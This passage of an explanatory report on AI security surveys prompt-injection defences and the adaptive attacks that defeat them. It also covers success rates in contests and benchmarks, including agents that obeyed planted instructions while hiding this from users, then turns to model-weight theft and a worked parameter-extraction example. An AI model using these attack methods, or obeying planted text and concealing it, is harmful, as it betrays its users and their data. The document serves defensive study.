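Marking untrusted text takes less work because the model needs no new training. In spotlighting, the developer adds markers that show the model which text to trust. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model reads the request last. Both methods add only a little text, but they depend on the model responding correctly to these cues.

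A filter is a separate program, usually a small AI model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything suspicious. A company can add one without changing its agent, but false alarms stop legitimate work. Filters also have trouble with planted text that looks like routine office business, as the EchoLeak email did. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

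Some detectors rely on a secret test. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the material it read rather than from the user. The extra run increases computing costs.

### What happened when attackers could adapt

Developers mostly tested these defences on fixed collections of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against an attacker who could study each defence and respond. Two of the defences mainly targeted jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

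The attacks all worked by trial and error. An attacker tried some text, scored how well it worked, and revised the promising versions. In some experiments, a language model did the rewriting. In others, the researchers trained an attacking model on its own successes and failures, or used the target model's internal calculations to choose the tokens. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

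Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for agents, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against a specially trained model called MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
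| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
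| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attackers had plenty of computing power and could see how confident the filters were in each decision, so these rates do not predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the attackers because security engineers judge a defence by the strongest attacker it can withstand. They still consider filters useful for stopping careless attacks. Their results show that none of the 12 defences should be the only protection for something valuable.

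People were still better attackers than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios. The human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

### What developers have tried since

*The Attacker Moves Second* changed how researchers test defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeated its comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over several existing defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues found a larger increase. The 2026 paper proposes training the model to check whether an action serves the user's task, because hostile text can look harmless.

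OpenAI has put much more computing power into training. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by playing against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their task. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This result is impressive, but a model should do well against the attacker that helped train it.

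More training examples do not always make agents safer. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for a different weakness. A model might resist an injection because it recognises that stealing data is wrong, but not recognise that a stranger's email has no authority to instruct it. The team therefore gave its attackers harmless goals. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session, and the planted text tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading.

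Sixteen AI agents in eight teams shared notes and made up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most resistant model they attacked was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the defences outside the model switched off. Over the first 150 attempts, it resisted attack in all 100 scenarios when a weaker Gemini model ran the attack, but in only 87 when Gemini 4 Argon itself did. By the end of the full search, it had resisted attack in 66. A good score against today's attackers may therefore not last once attackers have stronger models. Kurakin and colleagues advise developers not to rely on training alone.

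### Separating planning from reading

None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* tried to use the software around the model to restore the boundary between commands and data. The best-known design that does this is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models and letting only one of them read untrusted text.

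Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the latest invoice from the accountant and forward it to the finance team. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that in CaMeL, a planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, picks out the invoice and forwards it. When the program needs information from an email, it calls a reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value such as an invoice number. A hostile email might make the reading model return the wrong number, but it cannot add a payment to the program.

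The wrong value could still do harm if it were, for example, the address to send the invoice to. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may see it. Ordinary code checks this record before each action and can stop the invoice from going to an address that a stranger supplied.

The protection covers the assistant's actions better than the text it writes. In the earlier example, a planted message could not get the deadline email marked as read, because a program for answering the user's question would have no such step. But if the reader received the whole inbox at once, the planted text might still cause it to leave the deadline out of the summary. Narisetty and colleagues point to two further gaps. Secrets can leak indirectly when a program's next step depends on a confidential value and an outsider can see which step it took. And if a user pastes a stranger's text into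 a request, the planner will treat it as trusted.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. The planner has to decide what to do before the agent reads the emails, so it struggles with a request such as "do whatever Maria asks in her message". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most defences cannot support tasks that depend in this way on what the agent reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer screen, but the planner has to write long programs that allow for everything the screen might show.

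With a strong model, the loss in completed tasks can be fairly small. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's own results on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the injections that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded.

Weaker models have much more trouble. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL and several similar defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run cheaply. They made 13,935 attempts to attack each defence:

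| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT have the agent's own model write the rules or plan that ordinary code then enforces. If the model writes a rule that is too permissive, the code lets the attack through. A mistake in one of CaMeL's programs usually keeps the program from running, which is safer but leaves the user without a result. On one model, this happened 68% of the time.

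CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed, takes its rules from the tools' descriptions. It also refuses to send, pay or delete anything unless the user's request named the recipient, amount or object. This prevents an attacker from using a planted email to choose where money goes. It also prevents an assistant from paying a bill using account details that appear only in the bill, unless the user confirms them.

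These results are encouraging, but the main test used fixed attacks, the same method that had made earlier defences look strong. Xu and colleagues added two attacks aimed at CapLite's design, and neither worked. Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for ordinary attacks. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often. There is still good reason to expect these designs to hold up better than filters, because an attacker has to get past a fixed rule rather than find wording that a model fails to recognise.

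### Limiting what an agent may combine

A company can also reduce the danger without a new architecture, by deciding what each agent may do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties that are dangerous together:

- the agent processes text from untrustworthy sources;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

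An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should have human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule developed from Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment that holds no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft. Each restriction blocks theft of the inbox but removes something the user might want. The rule takes almost no computing power to apply, but a useful email assistant nearly always needs all three properties.

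The rule depends on an accurate list of what an agent can do, and EchoLeak shows how easily someone could get that list wrong. Copilot loaded images automatically, which gave it a way to communicate with outsiders, but a designer might have concluded that it had none because it could not send email on its own.

Even a correct list leaves some risks. An agent that reads hostile text and private files but cannot act may still give its user a false answer, which Meta accepts as a less serious outcome. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, as saying that research has already shown attacks working "with only two of the properties present". Fogel thinks the rule helps limit damage but is not a complete defence.

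### Asking the user

Many agents request the user's approval before they do something important. OpenAI's browser agent, for example, is designed to request confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. If the screen shows exactly what will happen and the user reads it, this step can stop an attack that has already misdirected the model, because the user can see that the action isn't what they asked for.

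This protection depends on the user's attention, and each request for approval uses some of it up. Meta says its own rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, and that approval does not suit agents that work in the background. OpenAI advises users to check that each action is correct and that any information it shares is appropriate. That is sensible advice, but it gets harder to follow as the number of requests grows.

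The designer also has to know which actions should require the user's approval. In EchoLeak, the data leaked when a program loaded a picture, and nobody would have thought to ask the employee to approve that. In the case of the missed deadline, the harmful action was marking an email as read. An assistant that asked permission for every action that small would save its user very little work.

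## How often does prompt injection succeed, and are criminals using it?

In tests, the success rate of prompt injection attacks ranges from well under 1% to more than 40%, partly because the tests measure different things. Evidence from outside the laboratory is much scarcer. People do plant hostile text on public websites, but most of what researchers have found is crude, and few documented losses trace to it.

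### A contest with 272,000 attempts

In a contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 8,648 of 271,588 prompt injection attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools such as email, worked on code or operated a computer screen. Each contestant wrote text for one fixed place, such as the body of a message, and the agent then carried on with its task. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

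In all but seven scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and the attack stayed hidden from the user. Users tend to read an agent's final answer and skip the long record of how it got there, so an attacker can avoid suspicion by making that answer look normal. A program usually checked for the harmful action. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on requirements such as showing no sign of the injection, and every score had to be above 7.

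The concealment requirement lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the check in about 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies it took that action in roughly 2% of all attempts, four times its published rate. If the attacker wants an irreversible payment, the rates before the concealment check are more relevant, because finding out afterwards doesn't help the user much.

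The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try out a text and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 texts, of which 12.8% succeeded. The 3.2% rate also counts the texts they tried but did not submit.

Dziemian and colleagues say their results are an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn and do not measure how often real attacks occur. Contestants knew the exact action they had to cause, including details such as the ID number of the email to mark as read. A real attacker would have to discover or guess most of this.

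"Upper bound" is still a little too strong, because contestants couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges, and the concealment requirement excluded some attacks that caused the harmful action. A better attacker might also have succeeded more often, as Google DeepMind's experiments with teams of attacking agents suggest.

The models were current in 2025, and some newer ones are harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because some of the attacks had been developed against the older one. Models that scored higher on a difficult science test had slightly lower attack success rates, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

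### What repetition does to a low rate

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but sending a hundred emails costs an attacker almost nothing. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

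1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.995^100, or about 0.61. That leaves a 39% chance of at least one success. The same formula gives these results for the lowest and highest rates in the contest:

| Attempts | At 0.5% per attempt | At 8.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | Practically 100% |

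An attacker would need 139 attempts for a better than even chance at the lower rate, and eight at the higher one.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, and the contest provides good evidence of this. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again, whereas the average attempt on those models succeeded far less often. Much therefore depends on the particular text, so sending a bad one a hundred times is very different from making a hundred separate attempts.

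The success rate also depends on the scenario. Contestants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results by model. If they spread their attempts evenly and the other 24 scenarios were truly safe, the success rate in the 13 vulnerable ones would be about 1.4%, and a hundred independent attempts at one of those would have a 76% chance of at least one success. The chance in the other 24 would be zero, so the average over all 37 would be about 27%, well below the 39% that comes from assuming the same success rate in every scenario.

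A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results. One template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A single contestant supplied all 63 attacks that used it. An organisation targeted by such a person faces a much higher risk than the average success rate implies.

Attackers who can see what the agent does could raise the risk further by dropping texts that fail and improving promising ones. In the contest, successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace overall, but for several models they came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found a method that others could reuse. Many real attackers would get less feedback than the contestants did. For example, someone who plants text on a website may never find out which agents read it.

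The 39% figure is a useful warning that a low success rate can still produce successful attacks at scale, but it does not predict what will happen to a particular inbox after a hundred hostile emails.

### Higher rates in a newer test

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line, as many coding assistants do. The agents had 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, on isolated machines where they could do no real damage. The researchers placed hostile instructions in material the agents would come across while working, including files, file names and the output of other programs. The 56 attacks included attempts to steal login keys, corrupt data and create administrator accounts.

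The main results come from 26,220 runs on 19 models with no added defences. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions; merely noticing or quoting the text did not count. On average, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs.

That average gives each model equal weight, so GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several years old, counts as much as the recent GPT-5.4. Weighting the models by their number of runs gives almost the same average, 19.2%. The spread between models is much more informative, with rates ranging from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview.

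The 3.2% is misleading because a spending limit cut the runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as resistance to attack. They also used programs to look for concrete traces, such as stolen files or changed login details, and found these in 11.4% of the same model's runs. The average across all the models was 15.4%. Neither method gives a clearly correct rate, because the programs look only for particular traces and the judging model tended to miss successful attacks when compared with human reviewers.

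GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3%, even though it was one of the best models at completing users' tasks. It often mistook a planted instruction for a necessary step, carried it out and then finished the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have had no reason to investigate.

The software around the model also changes the results. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple test agent and reran them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of this drop is probably chance, since the contest showed that a successful attack can fail on a second run against the same model. But the tools also give the model a more structured way to act than the test agent did, which may have contributed to the drop.

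Explicit warnings against planted instructions also reduced the attacks' average success rate, from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks where the agents were especially vulnerable. Such warnings are easy to add, but the attacks were not designed to get around them.

### Why rates from different tests do not make a ranking

Published rates from different tests don't reliably show which model is safest, because the same model can have very different results. GPT-5 took the harmful action in no more than about 3% of attempts in the contest, but attacks succeeded in 26.3% of its runs in *INFUSE*. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 1.3% to 8.4%. These differences arose because the two tests used different attacks, gave the models different work and defined success differently.

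| Test | What the rate counts | Who or what attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Single attempts that caused harm and, in most scenarios, stayed hidden | Human contestants, many of whose attempts were exploratory | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Whole runs in which planted text influenced the agent's actions | A fixed set of attacks | 3.2% to 41.9%, depending on the model |
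| Kurakin and colleagues | Scenarios in which at least one of up to 320 attempts worked | Teams of AI agents that shared notes | 34 of 100 scenarios for Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red | Direct injections that worked | A model whose attacks had helped train the defender | 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI counted individual injections, whereas Kurakin and colleagues counted a scenario as lost after a single success in hundreds of attempts. The table therefore does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is hundreds of times safer than Gemini 4 Argon. By the repetition formula, if each attack attempt had only a 0.13% chance of success, a model would lose about a third of its scenarios after 320 independent attempts.

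Comparisons within one test are more reliable because every model faces similar conditions, but the results may not carry over to a finished product. Nguyen and colleagues found that the models most vulnerable in their test agent were not always the most vulnerable in the commercial tools. A company choosing an agent should therefore test the whole product on the work it will do, with the permissions it will have.

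### Hostile text on the public web

None of these tests can tell whether criminals are using the method. Google looked for evidence in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its search had three stages:

1. A program picked out pages with phrases typical of known prompt injections.
2. Gemini, Google's language model, assessed the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it was out of place on the page.
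3. People checked the results.

The first stage alone would have been useless as a measure of crime, because most of the pages it found were harmless. Many were research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted prompt injections to explain them.

When malicious pages are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a snapshot has 2 billion pages and one in a million contains a malicious injection, which makes 2,000 malicious pages. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would flag 1,980 malicious pages and about 2 million harmless ones. Only about one flagged page in a thousand would be malicious, even though the filter is right about 99.9% of the pages it examines.

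A second filter can leave few enough pages for a team of people to check. If it keeps 99% of the malicious pages and 1% of the harmless ones, about 1,960 malicious pages and 20,000 harmless ones remain, so roughly one in eleven is now malicious. A company that filters its own email has a similar problem. If it receives 100,000 ordinary messages a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 100 interruptions, even if nobody sent an attack that day.

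Most of the injections Google confirmed had aims other than theft. Some were pranks that told AI assistants to change their tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, while others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by directing them to a page that never finished loading.

A small number tried to steal data, and several contained commands meant to delete files on a user's computer. These were mostly simple, and Google thought the file-deletion example unlikely to succeed. Many looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The researchers did not find significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that security researchers published in 2025, which suggests that criminals had not yet adopted them on a large scale.

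Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. That is rapid growth for three months, but Google did not publish the number of cases. The scan also looked only for known patterns, so it could have missed some of the growth if attackers changed their wording.

The archive leaves out most social media and any page behind a login. A web scan also misses private email, which an attacker would use to reach a particular company's assistant. Finding hostile text on a page does not show that any agent read it, let alone obeyed it. The scan is good evidence that people are trying prompt injection on the open web, but it cannot measure how many attempts succeed.

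The security company Forcepoint also searched for prompt injections in the wild. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

That is a reasonable inference, but the organisers might not be criminals. Google found an elaborate injection that seemed to come from an automated tool for improving a site's search ranking, and such a tool would leave the same text on all its customers' websites. Forcepoint sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the more alarming explanation. Google has mixed interests because it sells both AI and security products and wants customers to trust both.

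### Was the Binance theft a prompt injection?

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of Binance's AI tools was involved. The published sequence of events gives little support for the theory that they hijacked the tool by prompt injection. If they did, this would be by far the most expensive known case.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September they invited another engineer, who was looking for a new job, to interviews at a fake company. The coding test he had to download contained malware.

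On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, then moved on to bitcoin and others. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

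The attackers already controlled an employee's computer when they turned to the AI tool. If the employee had access to the tool, the attackers could probably give it instructions in his name, much as they could have used his email. That would be misuse of stolen access, which even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would not have prevented. The attackers could also have used the tool to plant text for a colleague's assistant to read, which would be prompt injection, but Constantin's account contains no evidence of this.

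The AI tool seems to have mattered, since it helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two more, but it is harder to say whether they needed it. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal called the use of the victim's AI the real novelty. He said the other steps relied on familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and added, "None of it required a model." Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his list fits Binance's own description.

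The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "Vibe Coding"*, gives AI a larger role. Vibe coding means letting an AI system write software from plain-language requests. The article's basis is that the engineer in June clicked a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool. He downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. Someone looking for a different developer tool could have fallen for the same trick.

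The $6.3 billion should not be counted as a loss from prompt injection, but Binance's experience is still relevant to companies that use agents. A tool that can reach several employees' computers is dangerous if an attacker can instruct it, whether through a planted email or a stolen laptop. Narrower permissions help in both cases, while training the model to ignore planted text helps only with the email.

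### From possible attacks to documented losses

The number of successful attacks an organisation should expect depends on how often its agents encounter hostile text, as well as on the attacks' success rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one web page in a million contains a malicious injection and that 1% of these injections work. An agent that reads 1,000 pages a day would encounter an injection about once every three years, and an attack would succeed about once in 270 years. Across a million such agents, ten attacks would succeed every day. Most users could therefore never experience a successful attack, even if security companies found new victims every week.

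Such estimates are much less certain for email, because an attacker can choose a valuable target and send the text straight to it. The EchoLeak demonstration worked this way.

Google suggests that criminals have been slow to adopt prompt injection because it used to be difficult, and even a hijacked AI system often failed to carry out the harmful action. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and criminals use agents of their own to automate the work. The Binance theft suggests that criminals also have little need to experiment with prompt injection while older methods, such as getting into an exchange with a fake job offer, still work very well.

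The other possibility is that successful attacks are happening and nobody recognises them. The concealment results make this plausible, as does GPT-5's tendency to finish the user's task after following a planted instruction. A company that loses a large sum of money will notice and look for the cause, so a wave of such thefts would probably have left some public record by now. If an agent copies a confidential file and then gives its user a good answer, the company may never have a reason to look. The small number of documented cases is therefore fairly good evidence that prompt injection has not become a major way of stealing money, but it is little evidence of how often documents are stolen.

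## How can a model be stolen or copied?

Someone who takes a model without permission can get its weights, some exact numbers from inside it, or a different model that behaves like it. Getting the weights usually takes a break-in, an insider or a leak. The other two require only sending the model questions, so a paying customer can try them.

| Route | What the taker needs | What the taker ends up with |
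|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A copy of the files | The original model, ready to run |
| Parameter extraction | Answers with numerical detail, such as probabilities | Some exact parameters, or all of them if the model is very simple |
| Distillation | Ordinary answers, usually a great many | A separate model that imitates the original |

### Stealing the weights

Model weights are attractive to thieves because most of the expense of a model goes into producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but may be able to infer it from the structure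 of the weights.

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a company's model weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, tampered supplies, forgotten copies on less secure machines and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one of these does little to stop the others. To help companies and governments discuss how much protection a model needs, RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

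| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
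| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first security level that covers insider threats. A company that follows the industry's best practices, which is roughly what SL2 requires, can therefore still have little protection against its own employees.

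The levels are based on interviews with more than 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The levels are most useful as a common vocabulary, and the higher ones don't guarantee protection.

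RAND's experts also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data can leave. This could slow theft because the weights of leading models fill terabytes. If hardware capped a connection at one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to get out, while the same connection could carry more than 20 answers of 1,000 tokens each every second. But a popular service needs far more capacity, which would also let a thief extract the weights faster. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful, and others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use.

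### Leaks, insiders and break-ins

Few thefts of a leading model's weights are publicly known. RAND knew of at least one, and possibly two, permanent leaks of models that were among the best at the time, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak required a break-in, because a developer that shares its weights relies on every recipient to keep them secure. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

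In the best-documented insider case, a Google engineer stole trade secrets about AI infrastructure but, as far as the public account shows, no model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. The trade secrets concerned Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The conviction shows that an employee could copy valuable AI secrets over many months, but these secrets would have helped a rival build and run its own models rather than copy one of Google's.

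*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal one, so limiting large file transfers would not help. The paper recommends dividing the knowledge up so that few people know all of it. That can slow research, because staff can no longer discuss their work freely.

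A more recent break-in did reach some weights. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026. On 24 October, attackers reached its development machines through a cloud provider that criminals had breached the day before. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers obtained datasets and other AI-related data. The Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) adds that they accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, although Fireworks had at first detected no access to customers' models.

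An incomplete set of weights may be useless or nearly as good as the full set, depending on what is missing, and it is unclear from either article which was true here. The attackers may not have wanted the models. 林 links the incident to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell stolen access to AI services. For the customers, though, the intrusion exposed the same weakness as the Mistral leak, because another company held their weights and its suppliers could put those weights at risk.

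### Can a company protect weights and still use them?

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts the requirements that companies must start on years ahead. The requirements are designed for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The hardest part of SL5 is keeping a model secure while still letting people work with it.

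In this design, the developer's research network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", even more isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and run only approved code. Each enclave stays in one building, and its connection is too slow for anyone to send the weights out. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Staff undergo five grades of vetting, and two people must authorise critical operations on the weights.

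The aim is to make this possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft leaves some large questions open. Training a model across several sites may be impractical if the data has to travel on disks, and private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips also lack some of the necessary protections.

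The draft mainly covers a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, so it avoids much of the difficulty of serving the public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes how to run models for users on minimal, purpose-built components, with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. It concludes that proven technology is enough to build such a centre now. But limited connectivity and fixed software make the design better suited to national security work than to an ordinary chatbot.

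### Solving for a simple model's parameters

For some simple models, nobody needs to steal the file, because a customer can calculate the parameters from the answers. The clearest example is logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*:

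*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d *x*_d + *b*))

Anyone who sees the exact probability can undo the conversion:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d *x*_d + *b*

The left side is now a known number, and so are the inputs. The unknowns are the *d* weights and the constant, *d* + 1 in all, and each query supplies one linear equation. School algebra then says that *d* + 1 equations are enough, provided that none of them repeats information from the others. With two inputs, three queries will do:

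| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = 0.5 |

The customer can now calculate every future answer themselves. For example, if both inputs are 1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested model theft on logistic regressions they had trained themselves as stand-ins for a company's models. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries did not depend on how much data the original was trained on, so an owner might pay to train a model on millions of records and someone else could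 copy it with about a hundred queries.

A service can return only "yes" or "no", without the probability. Each answer then shows only which side of a dividing line the input falls on, so the attacker has to search for the line. Tramèr and colleagues still extracted models this way, but the more complex ones took up to 100 times as many queries.

The equations also get harder to solve as models grow. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. A large language model has billions of parameters and many nonlinear layers, and no known method can solve for all the parameters.

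### Finding the width of a production model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows that part of a commercial language model can still be stolen by attacking only its last layer, where the calculation is linear again.

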